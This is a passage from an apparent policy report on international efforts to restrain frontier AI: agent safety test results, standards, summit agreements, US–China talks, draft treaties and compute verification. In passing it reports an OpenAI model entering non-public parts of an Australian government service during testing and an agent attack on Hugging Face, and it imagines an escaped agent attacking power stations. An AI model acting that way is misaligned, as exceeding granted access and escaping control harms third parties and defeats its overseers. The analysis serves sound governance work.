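4. People who knew each language judged whether the agent had acted safely. Two other models, C and D, judged the same records.

| | Range across languages | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that model A passed | 33–57% | 46% |
| Tasks that model B passed | 14–35% | 23% |
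| Cases in which judge C disagreed with people | 15–36% | 23% |
| Cases in which judge D disagreed with people | 23–41% | 28% |

The pass rates measure more than danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly. Each model attempted each task once, so a pass rate near 50% in one language has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

The disagreements between judges matter more when a rule sets a shared limit. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people. When an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts, they classed the request as harmless. If a judge disagreed with people on 23% of tasks and always erred toward leniency, a true pass rate of 46% would appear as 69%. A model that should have failed would then pass a rule requiring a score of 60%.

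The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) led a second part of the exercise, on hacking. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that faults in the test machines affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may understate what the agents could do. Institutes that want to compare results need to agree on such details before they can agree on a threshold. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026, covering how to choose tests, bring out a model's full abilities and keep records.

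Governments that share a testing method can still differ in their ability to check the results. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined each institute's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the study found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. A government that doesn't run the models has to trust whoever does, and the United States and China would hardly accept that from each other. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later one.

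### Do one market's rules reach developers elsewhere?

Cihon argues that technical standards and common rules can turn agreement into practice. A multinational company that has to meet a standard in one large market may follow it everywhere to simplify administration. It then has a reason to lobby for the same rule elsewhere, so that local competitors don't gain an advantage. DuPont did this with ozone-depleting chemicals.

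The American state laws fit this account. Illinois based its law largely on those of California and New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law. Most leading American developers also signed the EU code. But a company can also respond to a rule by withholding a product. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU, saying that European regulation was unpredictable.

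Chinese developers show much less sign of adopting these rules. No major Chinese developer has signed the EU code, and Z.ai had still not published a safety framework in June 2026, ten months after the European rules began to apply. The AI Office could not yet enforce the rules then, so this doesn't show what Chinese companies will do when they face fines. They also have a large home market, so they can give up the European market more easily than companies that depend on it.

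China might agree to international AI standards through negotiation. It takes part in ISO's committee on AI, and a government-backed white paper in 2018 called for "universal regulatory principles and standards" to make AI safe. But Cihon reports that observers have accused China of using different national standards in cloud computing and big data to help its own industry. Chinese developers would probably adopt a common test format readily, but a standard that slowed them down would need Beijing's support.

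### Too slow, too friendly to incumbents, or too much paperwork?

Europe's experience supports the complaint that standards lag behind the technology. It took 41 months to produce one usable standard, and in that time developers went from chatbots to agents that can break into other companies' computers. Standards can be written faster, but usually by leaving some issues unresolved. The fast track for European standards leaves some objections for the next edition. The EU code took experts about ten months, partly because they described procedures and left the thresholds to the companies.

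Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that many overlapping bodies can adapt faster than a central one, and that if one fails, the others can carry on. Their argument is good where several approaches can coexist, as they can in testing, but weaker where rivals need to move in lockstep, because those that followed different bodies' limits would not be under the same restraint.

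Critics also worry that established companies write the rules. Their experts often know the technology best, and the companies can spare staff for years of meetings. The European Ombudsman has looked into a complaint about the transparency of the European standards process and the range of experts on its AI committee. But in 2019 Cihon worried that leading AI organizations were absent from standards work and that the resulting standards would miss the most serious risks. Excluding developers would therefore have drawbacks too. Lawmakers can protect smaller companies more directly by exempting them, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

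The hardest objection to answer is that standards produce empty paperwork. ISO/IEC 42001 and the new European standard assess how an organization manages AI, and a well-managed company can still build a dangerous model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. Illinois's annual audits partly answer this objection, but the auditors will check whether companies comply with "their own standards", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it.

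An audit of that kind can catch a company that breaks its promises, which Responsible Care could not do, but it can't catch one that promised too little. Audacy reported a related objection to the Illinois bill from TechNet, an industry group, which said auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety. A common threshold would make their work less subjective and let each developer know when its rivals had to stop, but none of the three state laws sets one.

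## What have states agreed, and has it changed what they do?

National governments have not set a common threshold for dangerous AI, although some promised to work on one. In Seoul in May 2024, at the second in a series of AI summits, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out when a frontier model's risks become severe. They aimed to have proposals to discuss before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds, and no government faced consequences for that.

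### What the agreements require

| Agreement | Who takes part | What they have to do | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Keep meeting and build a shared understanding of the risks | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | Work on thresholds for severe risks | None |
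| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organizations, including China but not the US or the UK | Pursue broad aims, such as open and sustainable AI | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organizations, including the US, the UK and China | Cooperate voluntarily, largely on spreading AI's benefits | None |
| Council of Europe convention, open for signature since September 2024 | Signatories include the EU, the UK and the US, but not China | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Members report to one another |
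| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, created in August 2025 | All UN members may join the dialogue | Discuss AI and receive the panel's reports | None |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, launched in July 2026 | 29 countries, including China | Share AI technology and cooperate on governing it | No known penalties |
| US–China agreement, September 2026 | The US and China | Hold talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents | None |

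None of these agreements limits how capable a model may be or how fast anyone may build it. The summits attracted more signatures as they moved away from catastrophic risk, the main subject at Bletchley. A government gives up little by signing or refusing to sign a broad statement. For example, the United Kingdom declined to sign in Paris, partly because it thought the text dealt too weakly with national security, but it kept testing frontier models at its own institute.

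The Council of Europe convention is the only one of these agreements written as a binding treaty, but it mostly doesn't cover the race to develop AI. Countries that join must apply it to public authorities, but they can choose how to address risks from private companies and need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The Biden administration signed it for the United States four months before leaving office, but without ratification the signature did not bind the next administration.

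The UN panel's 40 experts summarize the evidence each year but do not recommend policies, and their mandate excludes military uses of AI. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the UN can do much more. It generally cannot override powerful members, it lacks technical staff, and it works by consensus, which pushes agreements toward what the least willing country will accept.

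No major Western democracy belongs to China's new organization, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of depending on a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many governments would therefore want assured access to AI before accepting limits on it, much as China and India wanted money before giving up CFCs.

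### How Washington and Beijing started talking again

The United States and China matter most to a slowdown. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but according to Brookings, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding about AI that the two countries had reached before the new talks. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

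Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Their governments had not held one for two years, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

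They published separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | Established | The two sides agree to establish them |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
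| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The duties are nearly identical, and the largest difference is the name. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term, but China's text did not use it. The two countries agreed to discuss AI in general, though a reader used to the older meaning of "super intelligence" could easily think they had agreed to discuss the most dangerous future systems.

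Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) devotes two sentences to AI and also covers tariffs, drug enforcement and other subjects. The Chinese and U.S. militaries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That could matter for AI too, since an attack by an escaped AI agent might look like a military operation.

Bessent described the American aims more fully on November 10, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not list this work, so it may have been only an American agenda. Sharing test methods would help both countries, but it would not require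 either to delay a model that failed the tests.

### An alert channel with no published threshold

For the channel to work, both governments need to know who staffs it, which incidents are serious enough to report, and what to do after an alert. They had not made these details public by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They may have settled some of them in private. But on October 3, a week after the announcement, the headline of Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still presented the system as a proposal. There is no public record that either government has used the channel.

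Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company and breaks into Chinese power stations. Chinese officials see an attack coming from American computers. A quick message that it was an accident could prevent retaliation, but a government that had ordered the attack might send the same message. The Chinese officials would need some way to check the claim, such as the agent's records or help in shutting the agent down. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for reporting an incident and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

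The US government also can't warn other governments about an incident it doesn't know about, and OpenAI itself was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its models. California's law gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state office. An alert between governments could therefore arrive too late unless developers have to tell the federal government much sooner.

Some incidents would affect only third countries. OpenAI disclosed that in June, during internal training and testing, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally and can presumably learn of such incidents in other ways, but many countries that an escaped agent might harm have no channel to Washington or Beijing.

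Even so, using the channel would give each side evidence about the other that another joint statement can't, because a government that reports its own country's accident gives its rival embarrassing and perhaps useful information. An early warning about an incident the rival could not have discovered alone would be evidence that the sender can be trusted with small things.

### The Shenzhen meeting

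Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent called an understanding about military AI one of the main achievements of the trip, and described it in three ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

- humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
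- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version covers every military decision, including a drone's choice of target. The other two cover only major operations and leave "major" undefined. A human can also be "involved" by approving a recommendation in a few seconds. Agreeing to even the narrowest version would take both governments beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But they probably want that much anyway, since neither leader has an obvious reason to let software start a war.

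The Chinese account does not confirm this understanding. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the official news agency's report. According to that report, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks so that AI "always remains under human control", and Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The report does not mention military decisions or the "minimum guardrails" that a brief news summary, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026), says the two leaders agreed to establish.

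The leaders may have reached an oral understanding that China chose not to publicize, or Bessent may have made a general remark about human control sound more definite than it was. Neither American nor Chinese commanders could learn from the published record what the other side had promised. Neither account reports a separate session of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen, although the September texts had scheduled one for November.

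On the same day, Trump spoke against global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He can oppose global rules and still want a bilateral deal, but a deal that limited American developers would be harder to reconcile with his position.

### What they did in the meantime

Roytburg describes looser US controls on chip exports as one of Xi's main requests in September. But on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. The most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy with a license was still Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own supply.

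The chip controls are much more concrete than any agreement in the table. They cover specific products, a government agency administers them, and companies that break them face penalties. But the United States imposes them on its rival, and they do not limit American AI.

Washington could favor restraint on AI and still support the chip controls. Amodei, for example, wants them in order to buy time for an American slowdown, though a larger American lead could also make China less willing to join one. A country could escape the ozone treaty's trade rule by joining the treaty, but the United States has not named any restraint on AI that China could accept in return for chips. If it did, the controls could give China a reason to cooperate.

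Spending supports the same conclusion as the chip policy. Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates that Chinese investment in AI would grow by 48% in 2025, to $98 billion, and that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion worldwide in 2026. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, which is less than those companies would spend on an average day. Much of the money pays for ordinary business uses, so the totals don't measure a race to superintelligence. But governments that expected to slow AI down soon would probably be warning investors, and both governments have been encouraging them.

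Each side also suspects the other of taking unfair advantage. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fake accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Brookings lists China's access to American models among the questions the dialogue has to settle. If copying works, it weakens the case for restraint on both sides, because an American developer that stays ahead also helps its followers advance, and a Chinese developer can keep up without taking the lead.

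Bessent's statements show how a government can pursue both policies. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for the United States in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November he promoted the dialogue and also said that American developers had to keep their lead, as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He said the agreement about military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why the two countries could reach it.

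### Would they have acted differently without signing?

One way to judge an agreement is to compare the governments that signed it with those that didn't. China signed the Paris statement and the United Kingdom did not, but there is no sign that China slowed its developers as a result or that the United Kingdom became less careful. China did not join the Seoul statement on thresholds, but the countries that joined did not produce any thresholds. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024, and by the end of 2025 its new president was trying to stop US states from regulating AI.

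These comparisons are crude because governments sign agreements that already suit them. That bias should make the agreements look more effective than they are, yet the differences are still hard to find, which suggests the agreements have had little effect.

The early summits had some lasting effects. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley, and the network of AI institutes grew out of a statement in Seoul. The summits probably gave governments more shared evidence and more people who know how to test a model. Both would be useful for a later agreement on limits, but neither has led a government to give up anything it wanted to build.

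The US–China agreement has had less time to affect what the two countries do. It has probably led to some meetings that would not otherwise have happened, and perhaps to a working channel of communication. It doesn't appear to have changed either country's chip policy, since the United States imposed stricter controls after the agreement.

### The case for preparing for a crisis

This record fits the view of Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House, a British research institute, that rivalry will block binding coordination until there is a crisis. Such a crisis could be a financial collapse caused by failing AI systems, an autonomous weapon that starts a conflict, or a loss of control over a model.

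They point to earlier disasters. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks and to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which hackers locked computers around the world and demanded payment, led countries to strengthen their cybersecurity agencies. They cite the COVID-19 pandemic as a warning, because governments responded separately and often improvised.

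In their account, a shock leads to effective rules when people see it as a common problem, when someone has accepted authority to act, when there are already institutions to work through, and when the main parties' interests line up. The opportunity soon closes as attention moves on. They therefore advise governments and companies to prepare now:

1. Draft treaties in separate parts that governments can adopt quickly, with red lines agreed in advance.
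2. Give AI institutes a formal role in a crisis, with money and stated conditions for using their powers.
3. Build technical means to shut down or repair a dangerous model.
4. Plan how to explain a crisis to the public without causing panic.
5. Set up private channels between governments and between experts, like the Cold War hotlines.
6. Have companies share more information about their models' abilities and failures.

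This is good advice even if the larger argument is wrong, because these preparations would also help governments that acted early. But the argument's three detailed cases are all crises, so they can't show how often governments act without one, as the ozone negotiators did. A crisis can also make rivals hurry, as the launch of Sputnik did. And the worst AI accident might leave nobody able to write the rules afterward, so the strategy depends on a smaller disaster coming first.

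### The case for starting small

Others think narrow agreements can come first and grow. Xiao argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even those. In September, Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that countries first accept something easy, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check one another's commitments, and then set up a global alert system.

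Small agreements could build the confidence that a stag hunt requires. Each time one side keeps a promise, the other has a little more reason to trust the next one. Officials also get to know each other and learn what the other side means by its terms. Wang Zichen, of a research institute in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts in September as an attempt to make relations more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

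Easy promises, such as keeping pathogens from terrorists, are almost no evidence of whether the US or China would delay a valuable model. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University points out, in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. Small steps could lead to a slowdown only if at least some of them required the two governments to give something up.

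### What has happened since July

The attack on Hugging Face in July was a small version of the loss of control that Wilkinson and colleagues describe. It prompted warnings from company heads and a debate at the Security Council, but no binding rule between states, which fits their view that minor shocks are not enough. The attack did not restart the US–China talks, which Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold. At most, it helped make incident alerts the first practical subject of those talks.

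Supporters of small steps can point to some progress. In six months the two governments went from planning a dialogue to announcing a channel and then, if Bessent is right, to an understanding about military decisions. The earlier talks moved just as fast, from Geneva in May 2024 to Lima that November, but then lapsed. Officials on both sides would have to make the new arrangements part of their routine work for them to outlast the leaders who made them.

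Neither view has been proved wrong, partly because they agree about the near future. An incident channel is both a typical small step and one of the preparations that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. The two views differ on whether the channel will lead to limits on AI without a disaster. So far, each step has left both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they published who staffs the channel and which incidents each side must report, that would slightly favor the gradual view. If either of them offered to delay a model or relax a chip rule in exchange for the other's restraint, that would be much stronger evidence for it.

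## What would a treaty say, and could compliance be checked?

Neither the United States nor China has offered to limit its AI if the other does the same, but researchers have drafted terms the two countries could use. Three of these proposals show how much the terms could vary.

The mildest proposal comes from the Chinese and Western scientists of IDAIS, who met for three days in Venice in September 2024 to discuss how to enforce their red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Under their Safety Assurance Framework, a developer would have to convince its own government that a powerful model was safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which governments would pause a large model if public testing institutes judged it too dangerous. The strictest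 proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades.

The MIRI draft's ban starts at a training compute of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

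| | Venice framework | Conditional treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Any states, through a new international body | Must include the US and China | The US and China lead, and others join |
| Trigger | Capabilities above an early-warning threshold | Training compute above a threshold | Training above 10²² FLOP needs approval, and nobody may exceed 10²⁴ |
| Main duty | The developer proves that the model is safe | States pause models with unacceptable risks | States stop large training runs and research toward superintelligence |
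| Inspection | Independent audits and monitoring after release | Tests during development, reports from cloud companies, site visits | Chip registers, inspectors in data centers, surprise inspections |
| Penalty | Possible loss of market access | Left to each state | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force |

### Which clauses are ready to sign?

Governments could soon require the audits in the Venice framework, because outside evaluators already test frontier models. But the framework doesn't set the thresholds or a clear standard of proof. The standard is "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" in the archived text and "a low probability of harm" in the version Gardels published. Scientists who disagree about whether loss of control is plausible would probably disagree about what counts as convincing. Each government would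 also judge its own country's developers, and a rival might not trust the verdict. Under the framework, states "could" require its strongest measure, approval by independent experts before training continues, but would not have to.

Scholefield and colleagues think governments could adopt some of their provisions quickly. Other dangerous industries already undergo audits of their security and management. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers, as banks must, and report how much computing power those customers use. The central provision is less ready because AI safety institutes would still have to choose the compute threshold, and earlier proposals put it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. They would also decide which risks are unacceptable, although the UK's institute has said that tests can't yet certify a model as safe. China had no official institute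 when Scholefield and colleagues wrote in early 2025, so their treaty leaves open who would judge Chinese models.

The MIRI draft is much more specific. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to give written, on-site approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP. Nobody could add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing model. The draft's ban on training would start below the compute used for some models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments have accepted caps below what they already had, as when the main naval powers agreed in 1922 to scrap dozens of warships.

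The MIRI researchers call their numbers guesses, because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous. A definite limit could still help, because crossing it would carry a penalty regardless of where the real danger began. The targets that students set themselves in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment had no such penalty.

The draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer, but leaves a new office to decide later which research to prohibit and which only to monitor. Researchers therefore couldn't tell from the treaty what they were allowed to do. The ban is central to the plan because better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, without monitoring. If methods kept improving at that rate, the limit would have to fall to about five chips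 after one year and to less than one after three to stay as strict.

The voting rules may be the draft's weakest part. The United States and China would initially be the only members of an Executive Council, which could order a surprise inspection or declare a violation only if both agreed. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have blocked action under the biological weapons convention. A veto would arouse suspicion, and both countries would keep gathering their own intelligence. But the treaty would restrain its two most important members only as long as each feared the other's response.

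A fourth proposal, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a scenario rather than a legal text, so it has fewer clauses to compare. It recommends "Plan A", in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan depends on the same kinds of checks as the other proposals.

### What inspectors could see

Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about the computations in one another's data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. They assumed difficult conditions, such as developers being able to train one model across many small sites. The table breaks verification into layers.

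| Layer | What it could detect | How it could fail | Does it exist now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Chips that go missing after production or sale | Smuggling, poor records of old chips, secret factories | Partly, through sales records and export controls |
| Locating data centers | Large buildings and heavy power use | Small or disguised sites | Yes, for the largest |
| Checking computations | Training runs above the limit | Tampering, or chips nobody declared | Pilots only |
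| Inspecting sites | Hidden chips and disabled monitors | Delays, vetoes, fear of spying | Not under any AI treaty |
| Embedded evaluators | Forbidden work at a known developer | Work elsewhere, dependence on the host | Yes, by invitation |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and false declarations | Fear, or a very small team | Some national and state laws |

Counting new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors. Only ASML of the Netherlands builds one of the machines needed to make them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a registered data center. Chips already in use are harder to count, because governments would have to trace them through old sales records. China also has its own supply chain, which foreign inspectors would have to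 enter. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to find and register every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The next table shows how easily the MIRI researchers think governments could find a hidden cluster, and how long the cluster would need for a forbidden training run. The times assume the chips work together at half their maximum speed. In 2023 the Biden administration required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

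| H100 chips in the hidden cluster | Could others find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |

A country could therefore break the ban with a cluster that its rivals might never find, but a cluster that small would take years to complete a much larger run. That delay depends on the research ban. If methods kept improving threefold each year, after three years 1,000 hidden chips could match today's 10²⁶ run in about six weeks.

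### What was the computation for?

Even if inspectors knew where every chip was, they would still need to know what the chips were doing. A data center that answers customers' questions can look much like one that trains a new model. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could fit slow cables that allow a model to run but make training impractical.

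A more exact check would let a government prove that it followed the rules without showing its rival the model. Harack and colleagues describe one that would work roughly as follows:

1. Trusted hardware in the data center produces a short code from the data and software in use. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them.
2. The operator later takes the data to a neutral data center that both governments built and monitor.
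3. Computers there check that the data match the code.
4. They run tests to see whether the computation broke the rules.
5. Only the result leaves the building. The inspecting side never sees the data, and the operator never sees the tests, so it can't prepare for them.

Inspectors could also re-run parts of the work that an operator had declared, one of several methods that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers. If 2% of the declared pieces were false, re-running 100 chosen at random would give inspectors an 87% chance of catching at least one false piece.

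Some of the technology for checking compliance already works. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have run agreed code on one another's private data without revealing the data. They used a family of techniques that includes confidential computing, a security feature of some recent Nvidia chips. Harack thinks it is probably good enough to protect commercial models, but not state secrets, because the United States or China might be able to break it. Companies could therefore start checking one another before governments could.

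*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also proposes building checks more thoroughly into the hardware, by sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that records or restricts the chip's use. Aarne and Petrie say the device could report how much compute a training run used, how large the model was and how much reinforcement learning it received. These reports would cover what a limit on pretraining loss misses. But the device could not monitor data centers that lack it, so governments might continue to race there in secret.

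These devices are not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that versions built into the chip might take three to five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model still needs research, and cites a source that calls remote enforcement through chips "highly speculative". China also couldn't be sure that a monitoring feature in an American chip had no second purpose, because nobody can examine the whole of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

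Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about separate devices attached to a data center's network. Older factories could make them, both sides could inspect them, and engineers might design and install them in as little as several months. Nobody has yet shown that the devices would work at scale. A government could fund the research without agreeing to any limit. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that even a project to build AGI develop verification technology.

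All these methods detect the training of a new model better than the misuse of an existing one. The MIRI researchers thought this acceptable in August 2025, because models then didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgment is now out of date, given how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration METR attributes to AI. A treaty signed today would also have to control what existing models work on, which the MIRI researchers expected to be harder and perhaps impossible.

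### Inspectors, evaluators and whistleblowers

Under the MIRI draft, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, up to 20 times a year. Arms control offers some precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and x-ray some of the vehicles leaving. A missile has to leave by road, but someone can copy a model to another site over a network. AI inspectors would therefore need to see inside the data center, where they might also learn military or commercial secrets.

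The draft treaty would place American and Chinese auditors inside organizations that could be doing forbidden research. METR did useful work of this kind at Anthropic, but at the company's invitation. A Chinese official at an American company, or an American at a Chinese one, would be less welcome and would have more reason to steal what they saw. Auditors also can't report on a secret team working in another building.

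Whistleblowers could reveal such a team. The draft would cancel secrecy agreements that prevent them from reporting violations, ban retaliation, and offer them and their families asylum. It doesn't offer payment, partly because governments might see payment as bribing citizens to betray their country.

The chance of a leak grows quickly with the size of a project. If each member independently had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it that year would be 18% with 20 members and over 99% with 500. Even a 1% chance per person may be too high an estimate for a closed state. Despite its size, the Soviet biological weapons program stayed mostly hidden until a scientist defected 17 years after the treaty banning such weapons opened for signature.

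Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that under any such system each side would still have to trust the original count of chips, the monitoring equipment and the people who settle disputes. Friedman adds that monitoring can't give a government a reason to stay in the agreement once its leaders or its relative power change. Friedman is right on both points, but imperfect checks could still give rivals in a stag hunt enough confidence to cooperate.

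The sources on verification are less independent than their number implies. For example, Aaron Scher helped write both the MIRI draft and the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues. Their agreement that verification is feasible would be stronger evidence if skeptical engineers had tried and failed to defeat a working system.

### How many countries would have to join?

The MIRI researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next contender would probably need a couple of years. Two governments could therefore start an agreement and have some time to bring in others.

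The United States and China would give up different things. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Two sites can't establish each country's total, but the comparison suggests that the United States has more computing power to put under limits. The MIRI researchers concede that the United States would lose its lead under their agreement. China would give up a chance to catch up by its own efforts, and it would have to admit foreign inspectors to data centers and chip factories that it prefers to keep secret.

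Open-weight models shorten the time available. The best trail the leading closed models by only months, so a limit covering only the leading companies would soon lose its effect. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a treaty with China could cover their developers. It would not cover Mistral in France unless the French government or the EU joined. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the MIRI draft only limits how much more they can train it.

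The countries that supply the chip industry, including the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, would also have to cooperate early. Taiwan's status is a diplomatic problem because China claims the island, but there is a precedent. Taiwan admits international nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States, even though it isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The MIRI draft suggests doing the same for chips.

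In the long run nearly every country would have to take part, because developers could move to one that stayed out. But an agreement could begin with a limited group, as the ozone treaty did. That treaty used trade to attract the rest.

### What would a violator lose?

The Venice scientists suggest making market access depend on compliance. Scholefield and colleagues, too, consider trade one of the two most promising incentives, along with sharing AI's benefits. The threat of losing market access would give a company that sells worldwide a strong reason to comply. The threat is weaker against a company with a large home market, and weaker still against a military project that sells nothing.

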